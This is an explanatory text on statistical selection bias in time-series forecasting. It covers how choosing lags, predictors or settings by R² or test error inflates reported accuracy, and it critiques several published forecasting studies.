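Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, ran a version close in size to the sales data, with 40 rows and 20 noise predictors. They used stepwise selection with SAS's default settings, which admit a predictor if its p-value is 0.15 or less. Across 10,000 datasets, the 95% confidence intervals of the selected predictors contained the true value, zero, only 42% of the time. With a 5% threshold, the figure would be 0%, because a predictor would enter only if its interval excluded zero.

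One predictor also had a weak real effect of 0.05. When stepwise selection kept it, its estimated effect averaged 0.168, more than three times the true value, because the procedure usually selected it only in samples that happened to exaggerate its effect. A lag with a small real effect will therefore look much more important than it is in a report that mentions it only because it was selected.

Lukacs and colleagues blame choosing a single best model from a small sample, however it is chosen. They instead fit every possible model (1,048,576 in this case) and average the coefficients, giving more weight to models with a better AICc. With this averaging, the intervals covered the true value about 96% of the time. However, the simulated predictors were independent. Lags are correlated, so the meaning of a lag's coefficient depends on which other lags are in the model, which makes the average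 harder to interpret.

A table of pure noise is an extreme case, since most forecasters have at least one lag with real predictive value. *Frequency of Selecting Noise Variables in Subset Regression Analysis* (Flack and Chang, 1987) included some real predictors among the candidates. In most of the samples, a large percentage of the selected variables were still noise, and adjusted R² was highly inflated. Breiman (1992) found a similar bias in Mallows's Cp, an in-sample criterion closely related to AIC.

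Kennedy tested several corrections to R² on simulated students, choosing the best 5, 6 or 7 of 9 predictors of the occupation each student expected to have. In-sample R² was always too high on average, by about 0.15 with 70 students and 0.07 with 150. The Wherry formula, a form of adjusted R², was the most biased correction in almost every experiment. One reason is that it estimates how well the regression would do with the true coefficients, whereas a forecaster has to use coefficients estimated from a small sample.

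The most accurate correction in 12 of Kennedy's 18 experiments was one by the statistician Charles Stein:

$$R^2_{\text{Stein}} = 1 - (1-R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-k-1}\cdot\frac{n-2}{n-k-2}\cdot\frac{n+1}{n}$$

For the best of 12 useless lags on 28 rows, it reduces R² from 0.13 to 0.03, while adjusted R² gives 0.10 and the true value is zero. But like adjusted R², it has no term for the number of models tried, so it probably did well here because it shrinks R² more. With a wider search, its estimate would be too high again.

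### Trends and persistence

A useless lag can also have a high R² without any search, if both series trend or change slowly. Suppose sales rise by 1 unit a quarter, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 4. Over 28 quarters, the trend accounts for about 80% of the variance in sales. If an unrelated series, such as the number of bicycles registered in another country, has the same mix of trend and noise, its correlation with sales will be about 0.8 and its R² about 0.64.

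A trend looks the same after a shift of a few quarters, so all 12 lags of the bicycle series would have an R² near 0.64, and chance would determine which was highest. If the analyst adds the quarter number as a predictor, its coefficient accounts for the trend, and the bicycle lags add no more to R² than any other useless lag.

Udny Yule wrote about "nonsense correlations" between time series in 1926. In 1974, Clive Granger and Paul Newbold showed that they can arise without a steady trend. They regressed one simulated random walk on another, unrelated one and often got a high R² and an apparently significant coefficient. A random walk can stay above or below its average for years, so a short sample may contain only one or two independent swings, and two such series can easily match by chance.

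The effect is weaker, but still large, for series that eventually return to their average. The two unrelated 40-quarter series in the discussion of cross-correlation each have an autocorrelation of 0.8, which raises the expected R² of a useless lag from 0.03 to about 0.12. Taking quarterly changes solves the problem for random walks. Strong autocorrelation in the regression's residuals is a sign that the problem remains.

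The target's own lags raise a different problem, because persistence in sales is real and useful. If a series depends only on its previous value, with an autocorrelation of φ, then in a long sample a regression on lag 1 has an R² of φ². The persistence forecast, which repeats the last value, has an R² of 2φ − 1. At φ = 0.9 these are 0.81 and 0.80. The regression's squared error is only 5% lower than the persistence forecast's, so nearly all of the 0.81 comes from the series moving slowly. For the same reason, a forecast of the S&P 500 share index can have a correlation above 0.99 with the index and no forecasting skill.

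### Test R² depends on the benchmark

R² computed on test data doesn't automatically rise when lags are added, but it depends on which benchmark's squared error the analyst divides by. Suppose sales in the 8 test quarters are 60, 58, 63, 62, 66, 64, 69 and 70, and the model's errors are 3, −2, 4, −3, 5, −2, 4 and 3. The squared errors add up to 92. Sales averaged 52 over the training quarters and were 59 in the last one.

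| Benchmark | Benchmark's total squared error | Test R² of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 8 test quarters (64) | 122 | 0.25 |
| Mean of the training quarters (52) | 1,274 | 0.93 |
| Persistence, updated each quarter | 77 | −0.19 |

The forecasts are identical in all three rows. Sales had risen since the training period, so almost any forecast beats the training mean. The training mean's total squared error equals that of the test mean plus 8 times the squared gap between the two means, here 8 × 12². The training-mean version of R² is therefore always at least as high as the test-mean version, and much higher if the series has moved to a new level.

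The test mean is a stricter benchmark, but forecasters can't know the average of the next 8 quarters in advance. They can use persistence, which is better than the model in this example. An analyst who reports "a test R² of 0.93" without naming the benchmark has not shown whether the lags are useful.

Test R² can be negative, as in the last row, because the coefficients are already fixed and can no longer be set to predict the mean. The model can do worse than the benchmark by any amount, so test R² has no lower limit.

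With a single test point, the test mean equals that point, so its squared error as a benchmark is zero and R² is undefined. The other two benchmarks still give an R², but it is of little use. Against persistence, the model's R² is −8 in the first test quarter alone, where persistence happened to be off by only 1, and 0.36 in the third.

### Training and test R² in one set of forecasts

Moreira (2026), in *The Granularity Paradox*, compared training and test R² for ten forecasting methods on Portuguese public spending on IT services from 2012 to 2024. Each method forecast a year ahead from annual, quarterly, monthly, two-weekly, weekly or daily totals. The paradox is that finer data give a model more rows to learn from but also more steps to forecast, 365 for daily data against 4 for quarterly. The scores are averages over eight test periods and use each period's own mean as the benchmark.

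The highest training R² in the results, 0.86, came from ARIMAX, an autoregressive model with an outside predictor, on the annual data. There were only 13 annual observations and each test period contained one, so there is no test R² to compare with the 0.86.

The quarterly data, with 52 observations, are the closest to the sales example. All ten methods had a negative test R². An analyst who chose by training R² would have picked XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and had the highest training R² (0.67) but the worst test R² (−7.64). N-BEATS, a neural network, had the lowest training R² (−0.29) and the best test R² (−2.81). Linear regression was second best on both, so the ranking did not simply reverse.

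Test R² is a poor guide to the size of the errors. The linear regression on time missed the year's total spending by about 16% with both quarterly and monthly data, but its test R² was −3.15 on the quarterly data and −0.29 on the monthly. R² depends on the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error from predicting the test mean. Four quarterly totals within one year probably differ little from their mean, which makes the second error small and the ratio large. A sales analyst with 8 test quarters faces a milder form of the same problem.

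On daily data, persistence had a training R² of 0.78 and a test R² of −1.12. Persistence has no coefficients, so it can't have overfitted, although Moreira treats the result as an illusion created by in-sample fit. The training figure presumably measures forecasts one day ahead, while in the test the method repeated the last value for a whole year. If so, the gap comes from the longer horizon, which is a good reason to score lags at the horizon the forecaster needs.

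A high training R² sometimes holds up in testing. With 4,754 daily observations, an LSTM network had an R² of 0.67 in training and 0.66 in testing, while XGBoost's fell from 0.70 to 0.30. These results come from a single series and one random seed, so the rankings may not carry over to other data.

### An El Niño lag

Two published studies chose a lag by R², and how much that choice matters depends on how each study used the lag. In *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, Vera-Valdés (2026) asks whether global warming has sped up. El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, raises global temperature some months later, so the regression includes a lagged El Niño index, along with sunspot numbers and a trend.

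Vera-Valdés tried lags of 0 to 8 months and kept the one with the highest R² averaged over five temperature datasets. Because the index begins well before 1970, all nine candidates used the same 672 months, from 1970 to 2025. They also had the same number of coefficients, so R², adjusted R², AIC and BIC rank them identically. A lag of 3 months had the highest R² in all five datasets and with each of three trend shapes.

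For one of those shapes, the average R² was 0.895 at lag 3 and 0.878 at lag 0. The difference is 14% of the variance that the lag-0 model left unexplained, though it looks small in R² because the warming trend accounts for most of the variance. With 672 independent months, the best of nine lags with no predictive value would typically explain about 0.5% of the remaining variance, or 5% if autocorrelation cut the number of independent months to a tenth. The gain is therefore unlikely to be due to luck in the search.

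The study set out to measure the acceleration, not the lag. Vera-Valdés re-estimated the acceleration at lags 0 to 6. It changed by at most about a fifth of its standard error and remained positive in every dataset, with p-values no higher than 0.013. Within that range, a reader can accept the result without trusting the choice of 3 months, but the check leaves out lags 7 and 8.

R² would have been a poor way to judge whether warming had accelerated. Adjusted R² was only 0.006 to 0.014 higher with the first accelerating trend than with a constant warming rate, yet BIC favored acceleration by 30 to 84 points. Vera-Valdés corrected for a different search, over 432 possible end dates for the data. Without that correction, acceleration would have appeared significant six to seven and a half years earlier in the three datasets that passed the corrected test.

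### An influenza lag

Shih, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Infodemiology of Influenza-like Illness*, forecast weekly emergency visits for flu-like illness in Taiwan from Google searches for symptoms, temperature and humidity. They used 156 weeks of data from 2016 to 2018. They compared 120 combinations of predictors by adjusted R², then compared lags of 1 to 12 weeks by the same measure. They describe splitting the data into two thirds for training and one third for testing only after these steps. If they worked in that order, they chose the lag using data that included the test weeks.

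That step probably did little damage. The one-week lag had an adjusted R² of 0.576, while the best of 12 useless, independent lags on 156 rows would typically have an R² of about 0.02. The top combinations of predictors were also nearly tied, at 0.625, 0.623 and 0.623, so the authors sensibly ignored the ranking and kept all the predictors.

An R² of 0.576 does not necessarily mean that searches predict flu. Visits, searches and temperature all follow the seasons, so R² would be substantial even if searches gave no early warning. The study reports no persistence forecast, which would show how much last week's visits alone could have predicted.

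Shih and colleagues note that a one-week lag matches an incubation period of about a week. The match is loose, because elsewhere they put the incubation period of influenza at 1 to 4 days, with an average of 2, and people search for "fever" once they have one, after incubation is over. One week was also the shortest lag on the list, and the shortest lag is likely to have the highest R² whenever two series share a season and diverge slowly.

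The larger problem is that the reported accuracy appears to be in-sample, measured on the same test weeks used to fit the regression. For the regression with all nine predictors, the paper gives an R² of 0.693, an adjusted R² of 0.627 and an F-statistic of 10.5. These figures are consistent with each other only if the regression used 52 rows, which is the size of the test third. The published RMSE values also fit this reading, since they and the R² values imply the same total variance for all four sets of predictors.

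Adding a predictor to a least-squares regression cannot raise its RMSE on the data used to fit it, and the comparison of predictors follows this pattern. Adding humidity to the search terms lowered the RMSE from 2,529 to 2,527, and adding it to searches and temperature lowered it from 2,417 to 2,413. Adjusted R² fell both times, from 0.609 to 0.601 and from 0.635 to 0.627. The authors name the regression with all the predictors as the best model by RMSE, but none of the other regressions could have had a lower RMSE.

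They chose the settings of the other two methods using the same RMSE that they reported. They tried 8 settings for ARIMA, a standard family of time-series models, and kept the one with the lowest RMSE, 2,551. They tried 112 settings for an LSTM and kept the one with the lowest RMSE, 2,923. The regression's apparent win over the LSTM therefore comes from comparing its error on the rows used to fit it with the lowest of 112 LSTM errors. Neither figure estimates how far off next winter's forecasts would be.

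## Why the lowest test error is too low

The lowest test error among the lags tried is partly due to luck in the test quarters, and that luck will not carry over to later ones. Scoring lags on test rows avoids the automatic rise in R² but does not solve this problem.

### The lowest of several estimates

Suppose there are m candidate lags. Let $e_j$ be lag j's true error, meaning its mean squared error (MSE) over an endless supply of quarters like those in the test. Let $\hat e_j$ be its MSE on the actual test rows. If the analyst estimates the coefficients without the test rows, $\hat e_j$ averages out to $e_j$ over many possible test sets, so each estimate is right on average. But in any test set, the lowest estimate cannot be higher than any other:

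$$\min_k \hat e_k \le \hat e_j \quad \text{for every } j$$

Averaging both sides over the possible test sets gives

$$E\left[\min_k \hat e_k\right] \le e_j \quad \text{for every } j$$

Because this holds for every lag, it holds for the one with the smallest true error:

$$E\left[\min_k \hat e_k\right] \le \min_j e_j$$

The two sides are equal only if a lag with the smallest true error always has the lowest measured error, which rarely happens with noisy data. The proof does not depend on the type of model, the shape of the errors or how closely the lags resemble each other. The selected lag's test R² is also too high on average, because all the candidates share one benchmark and the lag with the lowest MSE therefore has the highest test R².

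Even for a lag chosen in advance, the test error matches the future error on average only if future quarters resemble the test quarters. If sales become harder to forecast, the test error will be too low, and searching for the lag with the lowest test error makes it lower still.

### Twelve equally good lags

To estimate the bias, suppose the sales analyst's 12 lags are equally good, each with a true error variance of 1, and the errors are normal and independent across her 8 test quarters. One lag's test MSE then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √(2/8), or 0.5.

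If the 12 test MSEs were also independent of each other, the chance that the lowest falls below x would be 1 − (1 − F(x))¹², where F(x) is the chance that a single lag's MSE does. Setting this to one half gives F(x) = 0.056, so the median of the lowest MSE is about 0.36. The analyst would typically report an RMSE of 0.60 for a model whose true RMSE is 1.

Independence is the extreme case, because all 12 candidates forecast the same 8 quarters. If a strike cuts sales in one quarter, every lag misses it and all 12 MSEs rise together. Errors that the candidates share cannot help one of them win. If ρ is the correlation between any two of the MSEs and n is the number of test points, a normal approximation gives

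$$E\left[\min_k \hat e_k\right] \approx 1 - 1.63\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\,\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

On average, the lowest of 12 independent normal values falls 1.63 standard deviations below their mean. The last factor removes the variation that the candidates share. The table gives the result for ρ = 0.9.

| Test points | Standard deviation of one lag's MSE | Expected lowest MSE of 12 | Corresponding RMSE |
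|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A correlation of 0.9 between MSEs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95 between the forecast errors. Two lags' forecasts would then typically differ by about a third of the error's standard deviation, which is plausible for neighbouring lags of a slow-moving series. The approximation is less accurate for independent candidates, where it would put the lowest MSE at 0.19 instead of about 0.36, because an MSE cannot fall below zero and its distribution is skewed.

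With 8 test points and ρ = 0.9, the bias is about a quarter of the true error variance. If the benchmark's MSE is 2, each lag has a true R² of 0.50, and the winner's test R² will be about 0.63. To cut the bias to 5% of the true error variance, the analyst would need about 212 test quarters, or 53 years of sales. A wider search increases the bias, though slowly. If she tried all 4,095 subsets and they were equally good and equally correlated, the 1.63 would become about 3.6, and the expected lowest MSE would fall below 0.5.

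Eight test quarters can also contain fewer than eight independent errors, because in year-ahead forecasts a surprise in one quarter can affect the errors of several neighbouring quarters. This makes each MSE noisier, so the lowest one tends to fall further below that model's true error.

### When one lag is better

When all the lags are equally good, the analyst cannot pick a wrong one, so the only harm is that she overstates her accuracy. In practice some lags are better than others, and she may choose a worse one. Writing J for the lag that wins the search, the two harms add up to the whole gap between the error it will make and the error she reports:

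$$E[e_J] - E[\hat e_J] = \underbrace{\left(\min_j e_j - E[\hat e_J]\right)}_{\text{reported error too low}} + \underbrace{\left(E[e_J] - \min_j e_j\right)}_{\text{wrong lag}}$$

Neither part can be negative. Suppose lag 1 has a true MSE of 1 and the other 11 lags have a true MSE of 1.1, again with a correlation of 0.9 between the measured MSEs. The same normal approximation gives these results:

| | 8 test points | 100 test points |
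|---|---|---|
| Chance that lag 1 wins | about 20% | about 70% |
| Average MSE reported | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Average true MSE of the winning lag | 1.08 | 1.03 |

With 8 test points, the search hardly improves the forecasts. A lag picked at random from the 12 would have an average true MSE of 1.09, against 1.08 for the lag the search picks. But the analyst would report an MSE of 0.83, and a manager who used that figure to decide how much stock to hold would keep too little.

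An engineer trying to find the true delay would get the wrong answer about four times in five. Someone who only needs a usable forecast would lose little, because every lag on the list has an error within 10% of the best. Measuring the error on new data would correct the reported figure, but the analyst would still have the wrong lag unless she repeated the search.

### Eight kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) describe eight types of leakage in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, including a search on test data. They define leakage as a spurious relationship between predictors and target that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. Because the relationship is absent from the cases the study is about, accuracy usually looks better than it is. The table lists the eight types with an example of each from the sales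 forecast.

| Type of leakage | How it could happen in the sales forecast |
|---|---|
| No test set | Reporting R² on the rows used for fitting |
| Preparing training and test data together | Filling a missing quarter with an average that includes test quarters |
| Selecting predictors on training and test data | Choosing the lag with the lowest error on the 8 test quarters |
| Duplicates | Entering the same quarter twice, once in each set |
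| Predictors the model should not have | Using a GDP figure that BEA had not yet published |
| Test data from before the training data | Fitting on the last five years and testing on the first two |
| Dependence between training and test data | Splitting at random, so that test quarters sit between similar training quarters |
| A biased choice of test data | Leaving a recession out of the test |

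Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 papers that had found leakage, covering 17 fields and 294 affected studies. They call this count a lower bound because they did not search systematically and most of the papers had checked only the text of each study, not its code. The count therefore does not give the rate of leakage, or how many of the errors came from selecting predictors.

They also examined civil war prediction in detail. Of 124 papers they found, 12 made such predictions, tested them on separate data and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and these were the only four that claimed complex machine-learning models were better than logistic regression, a much older method.

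After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than the simpler ones in three of the four papers. In the fourth, the gap shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 on the AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The errors included filling in missing values with training and test data together, and using predictors that stood in for the outcome. None of them was a search over lags, but leakage favoured the more flexible models because they fit spurious patterns more easily, and the same could happen when a forecaster searches over lags and compares a neural network with a regression.

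Another of the 12 papers had no leakage, but its test set included only 11 outbreaks of civil war. Its model had an AUC of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.95), and Kapoor and Narayanan found no significant difference between the model and any of the paper's four baselines. Nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models.

### Overfitting the choice of model

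Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured both harms on standard classification problems. They used kernel ridge regression, which has a few settings that the analyst must choose. In a simulation with 1,000 datasets of 64 cases each, they tuned these settings step by step to reduce the cross-validation error, which is the error on repeatedly held-out parts of the data. That error fell at every step, but the true error stopped falling after about 30 to 40 steps and then rose, because the later changes fitted quirks of the sample.

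They then compared a simple version of the method, which has one scale setting for all the inputs, with a flexible version, which has a separate one for each input, on 13 benchmark datasets. The flexible version can copy the simple one by making all its scales equal, so with the best settings it is at least as accurate. It had the lower score on the selection criterion in 11 of the 13 datasets, but the higher test error in 10. On a heart-disease dataset, the flexible version scored 37.0 on the criterion and the simple one 42.6, but their test errors were 22.8% and 16.7%. In the same way, a lag search with more candidates can find a lower score and a worse model.

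To measure the bias in reported accuracy, Cawley and Talbot compared two cross-validation estimates of error. For one, they tuned the settings once on all the data before cross-validating. For the other, they repeated the tuning within each fold. Tuning on all the data gave a lower error estimate on every one of the 13 datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. On a thyroid dataset, the estimates were 3.7% and 4.3%. Although they tuned only two settings, many of the gaps were as large as the typical differences between competing methods.

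Treating every method the same way may not cancel out the bias. Cawley and Talbot examined another shortcut, in which researchers tune the settings on five versions of a dataset and use the median settings for all the versions. The shortcut favoured one of their three classifiers more than the others, and it helped most when the tuning was least reliable. Comparing an LSTM with 112 settings and an ARIMA model with 8, as in the Taiwanese influenza study, could likewise give the LSTM the larger advantage.

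These experiments used 140 to 1,300 unordered training cases, so their percentages do not transfer directly to a series of 40 quarters. Cawley and Talbot expect overfitting in model selection to be worst when the sample is small and there are many settings to tune, as in a lag search on a short series.

### Influenza in China

Published forecasts do not always make clear which data were used to choose the lags. In *The prediction of influenza-like illness using national influenza surveillance data*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2024) forecast the weekly share of outpatient visits in China that were for flu-like illness. They used 126 weeks of data to train an LSTM network, 42 for validation and 41 for testing. The inputs were past values of this share, either alone or with a group of search terms from the search engine Baidu at a lag of 0 to 4 weeks. They tried 26 sets of inputs for northern China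 and 21 for the south, where searches for masks were too weakly correlated with illness to include.

They compared all the input sets by R² and three measures of error, and chose the best for each region. In the north, the best set was the illness rate plus searches for masks one week earlier, with an R² of 0.906 and an RMSE 16.75% lower than that of the illness rate alone. In the south, it was the illness rate plus searches for the names of influenza in the same week, which lowered the RMSE by 4.20%. Both percentages come from the same table of results they used to choose the best sets.

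Su and colleagues do not say whether that table uses the test weeks or the validation weeks. If it uses the test weeks, they chose the lags on test data. If it uses the validation weeks, the lag choice was sound, but the paper has no accuracy figure from weeks not used to choose them. In either case, the 16.75% and 4.20% are too high on average.

The rest of the table gives an idea of how much too low the lowest test error is. In the north, 15 of the 25 input sets with search data had a lower RMSE than the illness rate alone, and the median reduction was 2.3%. In the south, 15 of 20 did, and the median reduction was 1.2%. Mask searches may well help in the north, because they lowered RMSE by 11% to 12% at each of the four lags other than one week. The extra gain at one week could easily be luck. Even the 11% to 12% may be optimistic, because mask searches stood out among five groups of terms.

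A smaller problem is that the northern models do not seem to have used the same weeks. Dividing a model's MSE by 1 − R² gives the variance of the target over the scored weeks, which should be the same for every model. It is about 0.274 for most northern models, but 0.286 for the model using only the illness rate and 0.292 for the winning model. The difference is too small to explain a 16.75% gain, but it makes the R² values slightly harder to compare.

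Su and colleagues did use the test weeks in an earlier step, when they kept only the search terms whose correlation with illness exceeded 0.4 over 2018 to 2021. That period includes all 41 test weeks, so in Kapoor and Narayanan's scheme this counts as selecting predictors on training and test data. This step probably mattered less than the choice among input sets, since many of the terms had correlations well above 0.4 at every lag.

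### COVID-19 tests in China

In *Developing predictive models for COVID-19 positive tests*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2025) forecast the daily number of positive tests in China from Baidu searches, using 178 days of data from November 1, 2022 to April 27, 2023. For each of 67 keywords, they found the lag with the highest correlation between searches and positive tests. They kept the 20 keywords whose highest correlation was above 0.9, with lags from 0 to 10 days. They held out the last 3, 5 or 7 days for testing and fitted two tree-based methods, XGBoost and random forests, to the rest.

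The correlations covered the whole period, so the test days affected the choice of lags. The effect was almost certainly negligible, because daily positive tests peaked at 6.95 million in December and were down to a few thousand by late April. The December wave therefore determined the correlations, and removing the last week would hardly have changed them.

For their headline result, Chang and colleagues named XGBoost with lagged searches, tested on 3 days, as the best model, with an RMSE of 804 and an average percentage error of 9.96%. But in their results table, XGBoost with unlagged searches had a lower RMSE on the same 3 days.

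| XGBoost, test period | RMSE, unlagged | RMSE, lagged | Percentage error, unlagged | Percentage error, lagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 3 days | 690 | 804 | 10.49% | 9.96% |
| Last 5 days | 3,526 | 1,192 | 79.44% | 18.56% |
| Last 7 days | 4,488 | 1,832 | 93.21% | 39.76% |

Over the 3-day test period, whether lagged or unlagged searches did better depended on the measure of error, and with random forests the unlagged searches did better on both measures. An MSE from 3 independent errors has a standard deviation of about 82% of its mean, so differences this small mean little. Over 5 and 7 days, lagged searches had a much larger advantage, and it appeared with both methods. However, the three test periods overlap and all end on the same day, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

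The test error may also be too low because 10 of the 20 keywords had lags shorter than 3 days, including "cough" at lag 0 and "rhinobyon" (a blocked nose) at lag 1. Forecasting the third day ahead from these keywords requires data on searches that have not happened yet. Chang and colleagues do not describe forecasting the searches, so the test probably used their actual values. If so, these are ex-post forecasts, and a health department forecasting three days ahead would not get the reported error of 9.96%. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the model on other periods or places.

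### Large benchmarks, where reuse did little harm

The best reply to these worries comes from image recognition, where researchers reused the same test images for years. If repeated selection inflated scores badly, models should do much worse on new images, and the most heavily tuned models should lose the most. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by copying the original procedures to build new test sets for two popular benchmarks, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

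Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Models with higher original scores lost less, so each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new one. Heavy tuning to the old images would have produced the opposite pattern. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder and that reuse of the old test set was unlikely to have caused the drop.

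Another 2019 study, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared scores in 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. During a competition, entrants see their scores on a public part of the test set, but scores on a private part determine the winner. The public and private scores agreed closely in most competitions, and even among the top entries they typically differed by less than one percentage point of accuracy. A 2025 position paper, *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, cited both studies as evidence that overfitting from reusing test sets had not been a serious problem in practice.

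The reply is right about large test sets, and part of it also applies to lags. Image models make many of the same mistakes, as do models that use neighbouring lags, and these shared mistakes limit how much their test errors can differ by chance. This is why the expected lowest MSE in the sales example is 0.74 rather than 0.36.

The main difference is the number of test points. On 10,000 images, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 75% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points. The best of 1,000 equally good, independent models would score about 1.4 points too high, or about 0.4 points if the models' scores had a correlation of 0.9. The models that Recht and colleagues tested on ImageNet ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy, so noise this small could not change the overall ranking. By contrast, one lag's MSE on 8 quarters has a standard deviation equal to half its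 mean, while the lags' expected MSEs may differ by only a few percent.

Even 10,000 images were not enough to separate models that were nearly tied. The model that ranked first on the original ImageNet test ranked third on the new one, and the model that had ranked fourth came first, with nearly identical scores. Near-ties are also normal in a search over lags.

The exceptions in Roelofs and colleagues' study also suggest that small test sets are a problem. Some of the competitions with the largest gaps had a few hundred test cases or fewer, such as one with 209 public and 209 private cases. Another had more than 4,000 test cases, but they were brain recordings from only 7 people, so many of them were alike. The test cases in a short, slow-moving series are also few and alike. The study covered only classification and left open whether there is more overfitting in competitions to predict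 numbers, as in forecasting.

Later evidence is mixed. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of Kaggle, concludes that entrants can easily overfit public leaderboards. Its clearest examples are the competitions with the largest average gaps between public and private scores, so they show that overfitting happens but not that it is common. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes repeated scoring on a fixed test set as a slow leak of information, even if entrants never see the data. Its example is the ARC Prize, a reasoning contest whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. A score on 100 tasks has a standard deviation of up to 5 percentage points, so the best of thousands of scores could be well above that entry's true accuracy.

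### Choosing the datasets

Researchers can also search over datasets instead of models. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Cerqueira and colleagues (2025) ranked 13 forecasting methods by percentage error on 13 standard datasets, then checked how good each method could look if a study reported only a few of the datasets. By choosing 4 datasets, the number they say most studies report, they could make 6 of the 13 methods (46%) look like the best and 10 (77%) rank in the top three. There are 715 ways to choose 4 datasets from 13, so most methods rank well on at least one combination.

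The methods whose ranks varied most between datasets had the most to gain from selective reporting. Informer and TCN, two neural networks, ranked anywhere from 1st to 13th, and a favourable choice of 5 datasets could put either first. Exponential smoothing, a much older method that gives recent values more weight, was steadier, although it came 12th on one dataset. Raising the number of datasets from 3 to 6 cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%. Roque and colleagues measured how much selective reporting could change the rankings, not how often researchers do it, and they count choosing a small, unrepresentative set at random as cherry-picking.

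The sales analyst has only one series, but she can still choose what to report. If she tries 12 lags with two error measures and three test-period lengths, she has 72 results to pick from instead of 12, and moving the start of the test period would add more. Many of the 72 are closely related, so the bias grows less than it would if they were independent. A reader who sees only the best result cannot tell how many she had to choose from.

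## Input windows in recurrent and other neural networks

A neural network receives every value in its input window, and training determines how much each one affects the forecast. An analyst choosing among 12 window lengths has far fewer options than one choosing among 4,095 subsets of lags, but her full search is larger than 12 options because a network has many other settings. Its test error also changes each time she trains it, even with the same settings.

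### How a recurrent network processes a window

The list of numbers that a recurrent neural network (RNN) updates after each value, its hidden state, normally starts at zero. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, a study of forecasts of the S&P 500 share index, write the update as

$$h_t = \tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)$$

where x is the input, h is the hidden state, the two W's are tables of weights, b is a constant and tanh squeezes each result into the range −1 to 1. After the last step, the network multiplies the final state by another set of weights to get the forecast. The weights are the same at every step, so a longer window does not add any.

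For this reason a window is not equivalent to a set of lags. Take a network with one hidden number and no tanh. If u is the weight on the input, w the weight on the previous state and v the weight on the final state, the forecast is

$$\hat y_{t+1} = c + uv\,(y_t + w\,y_{t-1} + w^2 y_{t-2} + \dots)$$

With w = 0.5, lag 4 has 1/8 the weight of lag 1, and lag 12 has 1/2,048. A regression can keep lags 1 and 4 and drop lags 2 and 3, but this network cannot. A larger network can come close to that pattern if training finds the right weights.

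Distant lags are harder to learn from because training works backwards through the window and multiplies the adjustment by the recurrent weight, w, at each step. With w = 0.5, only 0.05% of the adjustment is left after 11 steps. If w is above 1, the adjustment can grow out of control.

The long short-term memory network (LSTM) reduces this problem with a second list of numbers, the cell state, which it updates mainly by addition:

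$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t$$

Here ⊙ means multiplying element by element, the forget gate f is the share of the old cell state to keep, the input gate i is the share of new content to add, and c̃ is that new content. An output gate controls how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state. The network computes all three gates from the current input and the previous hidden state. If the forget gate stays at 0.95, 57% of what entered the cell state remains after 11 steps.

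An LSTM's gates require more weights. With one input series and 10 hidden numbers, an RNN has 131 weights and an LSTM has 491, while the sales analyst has 20 training rows. Feedforward networks take in the whole window at once and usually have separate weights for each position, so a longer window does add weights to them.

### Few windows, mostly overlapping

To train a network on one series, analysts slide the window along it and pair each window with the values that follow. *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure and notes that it treats the pairs as independent draws from one distribution. With 40 quarters and a window of 12, analysts get 28 pairs if they forecast one quarter ahead, or 25 if each forecast covers the next four quarters. Neighbouring windows share 11 of their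 12 inputs, and at most three of the 28 pairs can be chosen without any overlap.

A longer window can therefore hurt on a short series even though it adds no weights to an RNN. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of BiLSTM Forecasting Models* (Albelali and Ahmed, 2025) compared windows of 10 and 30 steps in an LSTM that processes the window in both directions. On 1,426 days of temperatures, the longer window raised the test RMSE by 19%. On two hourly series with 35,044 and 95,936 values, it lowered the RMSE by 2% and 4%. The longer window removed only 20 rows from the daily series, which can't explain the difference. Overfitting is more likely, though the study compared only two lengths.

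### Settings that multiply the search

Besides the window, the analyst must choose the number of layers and hidden units, the method that adjusts the weights (the optimizer), the size of each adjustment (the learning rate) and the number of windows used for each adjustment (the batch size). Sitaula and Opitz describe a search over 3 optimizers, 3 learning rates and 3 batch sizes for each of 12 layouts of layers, which makes 324 settings for each type of network. Trying 12 window lengths as well would give 3,888 candidates, almost as many as the 4,095 subsets of lags. Their results also list a fourth optimizer, so the actual search was probably larger than they describe.

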